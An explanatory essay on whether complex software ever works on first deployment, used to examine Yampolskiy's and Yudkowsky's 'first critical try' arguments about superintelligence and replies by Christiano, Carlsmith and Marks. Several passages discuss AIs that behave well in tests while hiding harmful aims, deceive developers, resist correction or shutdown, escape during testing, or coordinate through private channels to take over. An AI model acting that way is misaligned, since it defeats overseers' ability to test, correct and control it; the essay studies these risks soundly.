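# Whether complex software ever works correctly on its first deployment

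## The claim and the words it depends on

Programmers expect to make mistakes, so they test a program, release it and correct the faults users report, often for as long as anyone uses it. For a long time, mainly software engineers asked whether a complex program had ever worked correctly the first time people relied on it. The question is now also part of an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will end in disaster, because some researchers think the most powerful AI systems will leave no chance for corrections.

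Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, made the argument briefly in June 2024, when Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Yampolskiy answered that this amounted to asking for the chances of creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs", and of its then having zero bugs for a hundred years or more. He thinks this is impossible, and compared a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He repeated the comparison on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), and said that never making a mistake is not a property of complex software.

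Yampolskiy uses "superintelligence" to mean a system superior to all humans in all domains. This goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform in any domain where a human can. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and choices match what people intend, so that a system capable of great harm does not choose to cause it.

The word "software" fits modern AI systems a little awkwardly, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. Yampolskiy described the result on The Great Simplification as a large matrix of numbers, in which a researcher may find one cell that responds to faces and still know little about the whole. A bug in such a system is more likely to be an unwanted learned tendency than a wrong line of code.

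### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. No large program has been free of bugs on its first run.
2. A superintelligent AI would be the most complex program yet.
3. Its alignment allows only one attempt.
4. A single bug could be fatal.

Therefore the attempt will fail.

Yampolskiy's sentence to Fridman states most of this argument, but the fourth premise is older. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued that a single failure of a superintelligent system may cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. Defenders of ordinary computer networks try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but safety for a superintelligence would require that no attack ever succeed, a standard the paper calls unachievable. Speaking to Fridman, Yampolskiy contrasted the loss of humanity, which can't be replaced, with a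 hacked account, whose owner gets a new password and credit card.

A forum post, *What are the flaws in this AGI argument?*, presents a closely related argument and asks readers to find the weak step. The argument is that humans have never completed a large engineering task without at least one mistake, and that an AGI with at least one mistake in its alignment will be unaligned. The second claim is much stronger than "a single bug could be fatal", and the commenter 1a3orn singled it out as the most dubious. Deep learning is notorious for working despite mistakes that developers leave in, and engineers in other fields do not treat one mistake as failure.

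Another commenter disputed the claim about engineering history, arguing that the general project of launching satellites involved mistakes but most launches of a specific satellite did not. Engineers can make and correct mistakes in the preparatory work, then carry out the task that counts without error. The post's author accepted the point and offered to add "on the first attempt" to the premise, which helps only if the first attempt is also the one that counts.

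### Bug, specification and failure

A small program might sort a list of numbers in ascending order and start by comparing the first number with the others. It would return 1, 2, 3 for the list 3, 1, 2, but it would crash on an empty list, which has no first number.

Whether the crash makes the routine incorrect depends on its specification, the statement of what it must do. De Gouw and de Boer, two computer scientists who work on proving programs correct, describe a specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For the sorting routine, the precondition might be that the input is a list of numbers of any length, including zero. The postcondition would be that the output holds exactly the same numbers, each no greater than the next. Without "exactly the same numbers", a routine that discarded its input and returned an empty list would satisfy the postcondition.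 If the precondition required at least one number, the routine would become correct without a change to its code, because its users would be responsible for not giving it an empty list.

A bug is a defect that makes a program depart from what it was meant to do under some conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. The ISTQB, which publishes a standard glossary for software testers, similarly defines a defect as a shortcoming measured against requirements or specifications. A failure is an event in which a running system does not do what is required of it. A sorting routine may have a bug from the day its author writes it and run for years without a failure.

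*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how a fault leads to a failure. A fault stays dormant until something activates it, and it then produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure happens only if the error reaches the service that users receive. Many errors never do. The system may never use the faulty part of the state, something may overwrite it, or another component may catch the error. Suppose a shopping site shows "no results" whenever its sorting routine crashes. If the routine crashes during a search that has no matches, the customer still sees the correct page.

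TimSort, a sorting routine that Tim Peters devised in 2002 for the programming language Python, had a bug of this kind. It also became the default in Java and Android, which put it on billions of devices. TimSort looks for stretches of the list that are already in order and records their lengths in a small table. The table's size was chosen on the assumption that each recorded length exceeds the sum of the next two, so that a few entries cover even a huge list. The code checked only the last three entries, which is not enough to guarantee this. De Gouw and de Boer's group discovered the bug when they tried and failed to prove the routine correct. They had to build a generator to produce lists with enough short stretches, in the wrong arrangement, to overflow the table and crash the program. Later de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*,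 proved that a corrected version always finishes and never crashes, which is a narrower claim than that it sorts correctly. Small programs are not inherently safer. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in a textbook search program that its author had both proved correct and tested.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger or beyond comparison. In the dispute over AI, "catastrophic" has a narrower use, for a failure that destroys what the system was meant to protect or achieve. Which kind of failure a bug causes depends partly on where the code is used. In a photo album, the empty-list crash means the user has to restart the program. If the same routine sorts nearby aircraft by distance in a collision-warning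 system, a few minutes of empty sky could shut the system down just before the next aircraft arrives.

A program can also meet its specification and still fail. A clinic might score patients by urgency, with ten as the most urgent, and order software that lists them in ascending order. The program does what the clinic asked and puts the most urgent patient last. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and observe that people may recognise the failure only after it has happened. AI alignment is highly vulnerable to such faults, because nobody has specified what people want from a superintelligence anywhere near as exactly as the clinic specified its sorting. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had seen no progress on turning phrases such as "make it good" into something a programmer could use.

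### First deployment and first critical try

A system's first deployment is the first time the complete system runs under the real conditions it was built for. It is seldom the first run. The sorting routine first ran on its author's computer, and may well have failed there without affecting anybody. Another forum post, *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, bases its argument on how rarely software works "on the first test". That is probably true, but we learn little from it, because a programmer whose test fails corrects the program and tests again. The first premise is relevant to the argument only if "first run" means first deployment.

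The phrase "first critical try" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that humanity is not on course to survive AGI. He applies it to the first operation of an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a misaligned system would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. More generally, it means the first attempt at which failure would be too severe to allow another. Yudkowsky allows that researchers can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from the fatal error itself.

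Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, uses the phrase for a more definite moment, the first point at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety depends on how the systems make choices and no longer on what they are able to do. This point might be reached with a single AI, several that could coordinate, or many that each seek power separately, and people might not notice it. Carlsmith also points out that "critical" describes how bad failure would be, not how likely it is. For example, sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water could contain a deadly poison, but this is so unlikely that people are right not to worry.

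Having only one try also does not make every mistake fatal. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) uses the example of a company that makes athletic shoes. Its designers can try one shoe after another, but the founders usually get one chance at the company. He remarks that programmers would achieve far less if they could compile their code (turn it into a form the machine can run) only once. A single-attempt project may therefore contain any number of recoverable errors, so the third premise does not support the fourth.

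The first deployment need not be the first critical try. The sorting routine had a first deployment but, in most uses, never a critical try. A company could deploy many AI systems before building one able to overpower humanity. The critical try can also come before deployment. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous, and may escape, while its developers are still testing it. If he is right, developers would need to take precautions during testing, because caution at release would come too late.

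### Three claims about working correctly

People who say that complex software never works the first time may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The *defect claim* is that no large program is free of bugs at release. A single bug, however obscure, confirms it for a given program, so it is by far the easiest of the three claims to defend. The claim holds for every system that shipped with the faulty version of TimSort.

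The *performance claim* is that no large program does its job at first real use. It is far bolder than the defect claim. If the shopping site sorts every customer's results properly on its opening day, the routine has done its job despite the empty-list bug. A single clear success by a large system would refute the performance claim but not the defect claim.

The *testing claim* is that nobody has relied on a large program without first testing it under realistic conditions. The software engineer David Parnas said something close to this in the 1980s dispute over missile defence. The claim is about what grounds people had for trusting a program, whether or not it then worked, so a long list of first-time successes would not refute it if each followed months of realistic trials.

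Yampolskiy's phrase "zero bugs" invokes the defect claim, but that claim alone is not enough to support his conclusion. If every large program ships with bugs, a superintelligent AI would too, and one bug could be fatal, then the attempt could fail. To conclude that it "will fail", someone must also show that nearly any bug in such a system would be fatal, or that the system will meet so many situations that a fatal bug is almost certain to be triggered, with nothing to contain the result.

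Yampolskiy told Fridman that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will run into trouble however thoroughly people have verified it. That is about three billion billion decisions, which is a good reason to expect rare conditions to arise but does not show that the result will be a catastrophe. Fridman objected that it is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI harming billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is in proportion to what a system can do, and that today's failures are limited because today's systems are. Capability does set the worst that a failure can do, but it is weak evidence of how often failures come near the worst. The weight of a forty-tonne lorry, for example, does not determine whether a fault in its braking software kills someone or lights a warning lamp.

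Yudkowsky's version doesn't depend on the defect claim. In his essay for MIRI, he says he isn't asking for perfect or provable alignment, and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A system full of bugs could meet that standard. His argument depends on something closer to the testing claim. He argues that nobody can run a survivable trial under the conditions that matter most, and that what developers learn from weaker systems may not hold under those conditions. Finding a large program that was free of bugs at release would therefore damage Yampolskiy's argument but not Yudkowsky's.

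## The case that software which must work the first time will fail

Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky both expect the first superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but for different reasons. Yampolskiy thinks every safeguard eventually fails, so no AI can stay safe forever. Yudkowsky thinks people could build a safe superintelligence if they knew how, but that they will get only one attempt and won't have learned how by then.

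### Safety that has to last

Yampolskiy says that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine". On the Lex Fridman Podcast he conceded that developers might do a good job with the next few models. He still expects them to fail, because a model keeps learning after it has been tested, may eventually modify itself, and is exposed to people who want to misuse it. Test results for ordinary software stay valid until the next update, but a system that rewrites itself can make its own test results out of date at any time.

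In 2016, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker made the broader claim that every security system eventually fails, and named it the Fundamental Theorem of Security. Their evidence is a long list of picked locks, prison escapes, forged signatures and broken codes. They don't derive the claim from anything, so it isn't a theorem in the mathematical sense. No observation could refute it either, since a system that has never failed could still fail later.

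The claim also has little to do with first attempts. If thieves break into a bank vault for the first time after eighty years, that confirms the claim, even though the vault had worked since its first day. The claim matters for superintelligence only if safety has to last indefinitely, so that even a small yearly risk adds up.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker make a better argument about testing. They accept that all complicated software has some bugs, and that developers can usually find and fix the serious ones by testing repeatedly. In beta testing, for example, a company gives almost-finished software to outside users, who report problems. Nobody could safely do this with a superintelligence, because the first serious problem might leave no chance to fix it and test again. It is also unclear what the testers would look for, or how soon a harmful effect would become visible. People can rehearse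 some safeguards by having a human play the part of the AI, but only for an AI about as capable as a human. Beyond that level, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think only one test run would be possible.

They also treat the result of that run as all or nothing, in that people either have a safe and controlled superintelligence or don't. They give no reason for leaving out the cases in between, such as an AI that does serious damage before its developers switch it off.

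In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer, and Yampolskiy added that people can control an AI only if they can explain and predict its choices and verify those explanations and predictions. Predicting exactly what a superintelligence will do would take equal intelligence, so people could have at most a probable belief that it was under control. Hunt and Yampolskiy do not accept probable belief when so much is at stake. But they also say that people have only probable belief in mathematical proofs. A standard that a proof cannot meet would rule out every AI, however safe, so failing it tells us little about how dangerous an AI is. People can also predict an outcome without predicting each step. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster, for example, can't foresee the moves but knows who will win.

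### One attempt and a deadline

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the simple methods that turned out to work. Researchers normally gain such knowledge by trying things that fail, and Yudkowsky says most of the danger comes from having no chance to learn from failure on the first critical try. He expects that if humanity could go back four years each time an AGI destroyed the world, it would find out within a century which ideas worked.

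Yudkowsky also argues that there is a deadline. Computer hardware is widespread and research keeps improving the algorithms, so he expects several other developers to reach a dangerous level within about two years of the first. A cautious company therefore can't solve the problem by building only weak systems, because a less cautious one will build a strong system soon afterwards. He thinks that having only one attempt would make the problem extremely hard by historical standards even with plenty of time, and that having little time would do so even with many attempts.

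*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, published by Yudkowsky in May 2026, replies at length to a common objection, that developers can test their systems, correct them after release and learn from earlier models. Yudkowsky lists features that make a project likely to go wrong, which he calls Murphy's curses: nobody can reach the system to repair it, nobody has built one like it, events move too fast for people to react, or one bad failure ends the project. He accepts that precautions help, but compares them to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless, so it falls if they stop working.

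His main examples are the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940, and two American spacecraft sent to Mars. NASA's records support most of what he says about the spacecraft, but they also show some limits to the lessons he draws.

### Viking 1: an update that destroyed the means of repair

Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. NASA expected it to work for 90 days, and it was still sending pictures and weather data six years later. No technician could visit it, but engineers on Earth could send it new software by radio.

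By January 1982 three of its four batteries were losing capacity. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that experts reviewed the batteries in August and that the project adopted a new routine to discharge them to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. Engineers sent the routine to Mars on 19 November but never received the signal they expected in return.

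They first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped, and sent commands to close it. About a week later they discovered that they had written the new battery settings into the lander's memory where the directions for pointing its main antenna at Earth were stored. The antenna still moved on schedule, but it was following numbers meant for the batteries, so it faced Earth only by chance.

To correct the directions, the engineers had to get a command to the lander. One of its two radio receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna, which was facing the wrong way.

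In January 1982, the engineers had prepared for losing the last receiver by installing a program that would make the lander transmit by itself if it received nothing from Earth for about two months. But the lander would send this signal through the same antenna, using the same stored directions, so the program could not help if those directions were wrong. Stations on Earth monitored for the automatic signal in February 1983 and detected nothing.

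During the rescue attempt in December, the team also left a required sequence out of three sets of commands, which made all three useless. The engineers also considered that the lander's computer might have shut down, so the overwritten directions may not fully explain the silence. In April 1983 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that contact was probably lost for good.

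Yudkowsky wrongly says that the antenna no longer pointed at the Viking orbiter. Controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. He also dates the update to 11 November. NASA's mission page gives that date for the loss of contact, but Mudgway's log, published only six months later, dates the update to 19 November and the emergency to the next day. Neither point affects Yudkowsky's argument that an error can destroy the mechanism for correcting errors.

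Viking 1 illustrates Yampolskiy's worry about later changes much better than it illustrates failure at first deployment. The lander had lasted about twenty-five times as long as planned when it failed after a change meant to improve it. By then, the mission was also no longer getting NASA's best care. NASA had retired the computers that once handled commands automatically, a small staff loaded commands by hand, and many experienced people had left.

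Still, the case is relevant to any plan to release an AI and correct it later by retraining it or shutting it down. Such a plan works only if the AI's faults leave retraining and the off switch intact, so it would not work on an AI that had learned to resist correction.

### Mars Observer: a familiar part in unfamiliar conditions

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992. On 21 August 1993 the spacecraft began pressurising its propellant tanks to prepare for Mars orbit, and NASA lost contact with it permanently.

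Its main engines burned two liquids, a fuel and an oxidiser, that catch fire when they touch. Helium, fed to the two tanks through connected pipes, would push both liquids towards the engines. Check valves, which are supposed to let fluid through in only one direction, were meant to stop the oxidiser from seeping back into those pipes.

The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) thought the valves had most likely leaked. In its account, a gram or two of oxidiser seeped through them during the eleven-month flight and condensed in the cold pipes. When the spacecraft released the helium, the gas swept the oxidiser into a pipe that contained fuel. The two liquids ignited and burst the pipe, and the escaping gas set the spacecraft spinning. It could then no longer keep its antenna pointed at Earth or its solar panels at the Sun.

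The board could not prove this. The spacecraft had switched off its transmitter for what should have been fourteen minutes, to protect it from the shock of the small explosive charges that opened the helium valves. With no data from those minutes, the board went through 59 possible failures and eliminated most of them. It found the leak most probable but could not rule out three others, including a short circuit in the power supply. The board thought NASA would very likely have known the cause if the transmitter had stayed on.

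Yudkowsky's account again differs slightly. He says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, the main engines were not due to fire for another three days.

He concludes that good preparation may not be enough. The engineers had experience with earlier probes, tested this one on the ground, and knew the relevant physics and chemistry almost perfectly. But they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth, or predict from the behavior of each substance what this particular arrangement of pipes would do.

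The history of the valves supports this well. Similar valves had worked on satellites in Earth orbit, where the pipes were warmer and the valves did not have to hold back the oxidiser for months. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 managers moved this to the arrival at Mars, because other spacecraft had had trouble after pressurising early. That experience led them to rely on a familiar part for far longer than anyone had intended.

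But after the loss, JPL tested identical valves on the ground and within a few hundred hours measured enough leakage to suggest a serious danger over eleven months. JPL could have run the same test before launch, since it required neither weightlessness nor a trip to Mars. The board also criticised the testing of the spacecraft as a whole and a fixed-price contract that limited how far JPL's experts could oversee the builder.

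Yudkowsky could answer that the right test looked obvious only after people knew which valve to suspect. New projects often fail this way. Even so, Mars Observer is evidence that careful people overlook tests they can run. For superintelligence, he needs the stronger claim that nobody can run the test that matters and survive.

### Many trials inside one attempt

A common objection is that AI developers get thousands of tries, since they train many models, most mistakes do little harm, and they correct the ones they find. Yudkowsky replies that this is a fallacy of composition, the error of assuming that a whole must have some property because its parts have it. He gives the example of a shoe company whose founders usually can't try again, even though its designers can.

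Yudkowsky's essay supposes that Mars Observer must have had some errors that engineers corrected, and the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board lists them. The software that tracked which way the spacecraft was facing had problems eleven times during the flight, five of them serious enough to put the spacecraft into a protective standby mode. It recovered each time, and engineers corrected the software in July 1993. They lost the spacecraft a month later, most probably because of a valve.

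Counting the software bugs would not have told anyone how the mission would end, and Yudkowsky's case does not depend on such a count.

He gives the same reply to people who hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check. They might, but if that plan fails, nobody gets to try another. He says he is not arguing here about whether the plan would work. This matters because, as with Carlsmith's bottle of water, we cannot tell how likely a plan is to succeed from the fact that we get only one attempt.

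The probability depends on how much people learn before the attempt. Yudkowsky agrees that experiments on weaker AIs can teach us something, and complains that critics keep arguing as if he denied it. He thinks Mars Observer would have failed much earlier without the lessons of previous probes. But he claims that such lessons will not be enough, whereas Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and Carlsmith put more hope in trial and error.

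### Why safe experiments may not be enough

Yudkowsky's best reason for doubting those lessons is an analogy. Suppose we test whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars and seeing whether they return it. An honest person would return it, but so would an intelligent thief, who would give up very little to gain our trust. Repeating the test a thousand times would teach us little more, because the thief would still be waiting for the billion.

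AI is hard to test because an experiment is safe only if the system cannot kill everyone, and we are worried about systems that can. Making the experiment more realistic therefore also makes it more dangerous, and a fully realistic experiment would be the first critical try itself.

An AI that reasons well may also know which situation it is in, so the trustee is a closer comparison than either spacecraft. A valve leaks whether or not an engineer is watching, so the right test will find the leak. But an AI with harmful aims might behave well in every test because it understood that it could not yet win.

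*AGI Ruin* also argues that some problems will emerge only in very capable systems, and that one of these is the ability to deceive developers about the system's own aims. Yudkowsky suggests that if we know nothing else, we might guess that deception appears about halfway through the sequence of problems. Half of the problems would then first appear in systems that could already hide them. The fraction is only illustrative, since nobody has a list of the problems in order. Researchers can try to provoke the later problems early, in weaker systems, but they have to guess which problems are coming, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still work in stronger systems.

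The trustee comparison gives us a strong reason not to feel reassured by good behaviour in safe tests, but by itself it gives no reason to expect bad behaviour afterwards. Even though the ten-dollar test fails to separate honest people from thieves, most billion-dollar loans would go well if most people were honest. Yudkowsky therefore needs a further argument to conclude that the attempt will fail.

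### From a hard problem to an expected failure

Yudkowsky's argument in *Irretrievability* concerns how little people understand about AI. He says that engineers who build space probes start with a design that established science strongly implies would work if nothing surprising happened. All their checking and rehearsal is meant to handle the surprises, and some probes still fail. He thinks AI developers have no such design. They have recipes that produce capable models, much as alchemists had recipes, but they cannot say in advance what will form inside a model or why it should stay safe.

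Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use their usual careful methods to make a contagious virus that stops people from ageing. He thinks a sensible engineer would refuse, because nobody knows what the finished virus should look like and checking cannot make up for that. He thinks they would refuse to build a superintelligence with present methods for the same reason.

Yudkowsky denies ever having asked anyone to work out safe AI from pure theory, without experiments, though some readers take the argument that way. He blames the misunderstanding on the mathematical papers that MIRI published around 2015, and says that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle. He thinks the missing piece is the ordinary understanding that an engineer has before building a bridge or a probe, which comes partly from experiments.

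His prediction therefore depends on his judgements that people understand AI far too poorly and that the change from safe AIs to a dangerous one will be larger than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. He thinks the second judgement is so obvious that denying it would be foolish, and he does not try to measure the change. His two spacecraft examples do not measure it either. He chose them because they were lost, and he says that most space probes succeed. They are good evidence that serious engineers can lose a mission to something they overlooked, but his prediction that the first superintelligence will fail depends almost entirely on his beliefs about AI.

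## The case that a first critical try can succeed

Most of Yudkowsky's critics within AI safety accept that a first critical try may come, but disagree with him about how well people can prepare for it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, written in part as a response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano (2022) complained that Yudkowsky often treats two claims as one. Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it.

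### What people can learn beforehand

According to Christiano, alignment researchers already have plenty to work on, including toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't yet answer, and standards for interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) that they can't yet meet. But they lack the pressure that usually makes people solve a problem. A company whose aircraft won't fly has to fix it, but a company will probably be able to sell valuable AI without solving alignment. Christiano concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but has a smaller effect on the science.

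Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, drew up a similar list of disagreements and was a little more hopeful about commercial pressure. Nobody can put an AI in charge of a power grid, for example, if it keeps doing unsafe things, and customers probably would force companies to correct such faults. But Yudkowsky worries most about an AI that behaves well because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and customers would not complain about that.

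Christiano also expects abilities to grow gradually. Present methods don't require a single leap from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as it becomes more capable. In Yudkowsky's trustee analogy, this would be like lending someone a hundred dollars, then a thousand, and so on before the billion. A patient thief would repay all the smaller loans and then steal the billion. But Marks thinks AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, in which case developers might catch early attempts and learn what to look for.

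Yudkowsky fears that capable AIs will hide the problems that appear late. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, the remaining problems hardly matter, because the AI wins anyway. If they succeed, they can find and study the remaining problems too. This is a good answer as long as the solution still works in stronger systems and researchers can tell that it does, even though an AI that still deceived them would look much like one that had stopped.

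The critics also hope that AI will help. Christiano thinks AIs will be able to suggest ideas, spot flaws in them and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should greatly speed up alignment research too. The same systems would speed up work on more powerful AI, so their help does not by itself give anyone more time. Christiano accepts that it would not eliminate the problem.

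Christiano thinks powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that no current plan for alignment is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. He mostly objects to Yudkowsky's confidence. Society has put very little effort into alignment so far, so Christiano thinks MIRI's failure to solve it is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

### Which AIs could take over

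Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the Moon landing as an example of a complex technical project that people got right the first time. He says people generally manage this by working first in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one. Whether AI developers can prepare this way is a separate question from whether they will face a critical try.

Carlsmith also asks whether the critical try has to come at all. It starts when AIs become able to take over, an ability he calls a "decisive strategic advantage". He distinguishes four kinds of this advantage and thinks people could avoid some of them while still using superhuman AI.

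An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any AI from gaining this advantage and should try. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI, by spreading power widely and continuing to improve defences. An AI that copied or improved itself very quickly might become too powerful for those defences.

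A group of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if it could take over by working together. This advantage is harder to avoid because people would probably use AIs to guard against other AIs. For instance, a country might need a superintelligent AI to defend its networks against a superintelligent hacker, and the two AIs together could then be strong enough to defeat everyone else. People could rely more on tools that don't pursue goals, or deny the AIs any private channel for making plans. Carlsmith thinks cutting off such channels may be an important defence against AIs somewhat above human level, but would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones.

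AIs have a *short-term correlation* advantage if humans would lose control when enough of them sought power within a short period, each for its own reasons and without any agreement. They are very unlikely to all choose the same moment by chance, but a war or a natural disaster could give many of them an opening at once. One AI's visible rebellion could also prompt others to join. Carlsmith thinks this danger is even harder to avoid than one that depends on coordination, because cutting off communication would not remove it.

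AIs have a *long-term correlation advantage* if humans would lose control even when the AIs' separate attempts were spread over a long period. This would be worse for humans than a short-term advantage, but it is easier to avoid, because if one AI escapes and another escapes six months later, people have half a year to deal with the first.

The premise that alignment allows only one attempt depends partly on how people build and use AI. People may be able to stop any single AI from gaining the power to take over. But Carlsmith thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably be able to take over together eventually.

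Carlsmith points out that training may not produce AIs that fake good behaviour in order to gain power later. People could then survive the critical try without having learned how to prevent such scheming. They would still have taken a frightening risk if they did not know beforehand that the AIs would not scheme.

### Bridges, bombs and rockets

The forum post *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that engineers don't need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it will be safe, as long as the blueprints are good enough. Researchers could likewise make many attempts at an alignment method before anyone built the AGI it was meant for. The post adds that before researchers exploded a nuclear bomb, they knew it would not set the atmosphere on fire.

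The atomic bomb succeeded on its first critical try, but it owed that success more to theory than to trials. A commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* observed that if you fear a bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to explode one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful. The physicists had a calculation that applied to the full-sized bomb.

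Bridge builders have well-tested theory and many earlier bridges to learn from. Yudkowsky complains that AI developers have nothing comparable, and *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* doesn't really dispute this. It assumes that people could one day understand enough to be confident, and its main concern is that someone will build AGI before then. The bridge argument shows that a first success is possible, but not whether developers will wait until they have that understanding.

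Another argument is about how much money and time waiting takes. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on its first full flight. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that a chief executive whose most powerful rocket didn't reach orbit and land safely on its first attempt was not qualified to run an AGI company, and that no other human was either. Readers objected that SpaceX could afford to lose a rocket and learn from it.

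One forum commenter accepted, for the sake of argument, that deploying powerful AI without a takeover is exactly as hard as building a rocket with twice the thrust of any tested before and having it fly correctly the first time. The builders can run any experiment except a test of a similarly large rocket. In the commenter's view, the problem is real but manageable if doing without that test adds ten per cent to the cost, serious but nowhere near doom if it doubles the cost, and a hard political problem if it multiplies the cost by ten. The commenter thought the explosion showed only that a Starship programme without failures would have cost at least one per cent more, or maybe ten.

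Another commenter replied that reliability is much more expensive than this. Even on a fairly generous assumption, they said, cutting the chance of failure from ten per cent to one would take ten times the budget and time. The first commenter thought this was irrelevant, because Starship's chance of failure had been well above ninety per cent and the question was how to get out of that range. That is a fair answer to someone who says the first attempt will fail, but it is less reassuring when everyone's life depends on the result. A one per cent risk would still be very high, and the next tenfold reduction would again take ten times the budget and time.

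The delay also matters if there is a race. If a project would take five years and safety adds a tenth to that, the delay is six months, and a developer two years ahead of its rivals would keep its lead. If safety doubles the time, the delay is five years and the developer loses its lead. The commenter accepted that a company might have to give up its lead, or work under regulations that ruled out the fastest and easiest method.

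The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky would put the extra cost far higher for AGI than for a rocket, perhaps at a thousand per cent instead of ten. If so, Yudkowsky's main claim would be that alignment is far harder than rocketry, and having only one attempt would explain much less of the danger than his comparison suggests.

### "Almost any program crashes"

Some arguments that AI will cause disaster start from all the AIs that people could build. In one version, almost any goal would be catastrophic for humans if an AGI pursued it with overwhelming power, so inventing AGI will lead to catastrophe. A critic on a forum objected that the same reasoning "proves" that computer programs will crash, since almost any possible program does. Another reader added that it would also prove that books are gibberish, since almost any possible string of characters is.

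Working programs exist because programmers write them with a purpose, test them and correct them, rather than choosing them at random. The proportion of possible programs that crash is therefore very weak evidence about the ones people finish. The argument about AGI needs the further premise that developers will be bad at finding one of the rare safe designs.

A defender of the argument said that most programs do crash at first, but users don't see it because programmers debug them before release, which would be much harder with an AI that modified itself. Another participant expected the earliest versions to crash quickly, so developers would go through many weak AIs before they had a dangerous one. But someone else concluded from the same prediction that if the code is that buggy, the first version clever enough to be dangerous is very unlikely to be friendly.

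The objection is a good reply to anyone who expects failure merely because an AI can go wrong in more ways than it can go right. It does not undermine Yampolskiy's premise that no large program has been free of bugs on its first run, because that premise is about programs people have actually built.

### The argument over misrepresentation

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky accused his opponents of wilfully misunderstanding the idea of a single attempt. In a May 2026 comment below the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, quoted four researchers who he thought had all misstated the idea to some degree, including Christiano, Marks and Carlsmith.

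One commenter explained the complaint with a story about rent. Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, and Bob replies that she is downplaying the importance of earning money. Alice knows they need money to pay the rent, and is asking whether they will have enough. In the same way, Yudkowsky doubts that people will learn enough before the critical try, whereas Christiano had described him as saying they can't learn anything.

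Another commenter compared the quotations with *AGI Ruin*, which the critics had been discussing, and concluded that Christiano had mildly exaggerated but found no fault with the others. *AGI Ruin* is extremely negative about what people can learn from experiments on weaker AIs, so the critics had some reason to read it as they did.

Marks thinks there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that people can lower it substantially by preparing with weaker AIs. People can study alignment in those systems, use them for research and make the world harder to attack. How much this preparation helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. The process ends either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the situation from then on.

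Marks agreed with an earlier commenter that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Neither thought Yudkowsky's essay had settled this. A commenter who had defended the essay conceded that humanity sometimes succeeds on a first critical try, and said they had no decisive answer to Christiano's reasons for hope.

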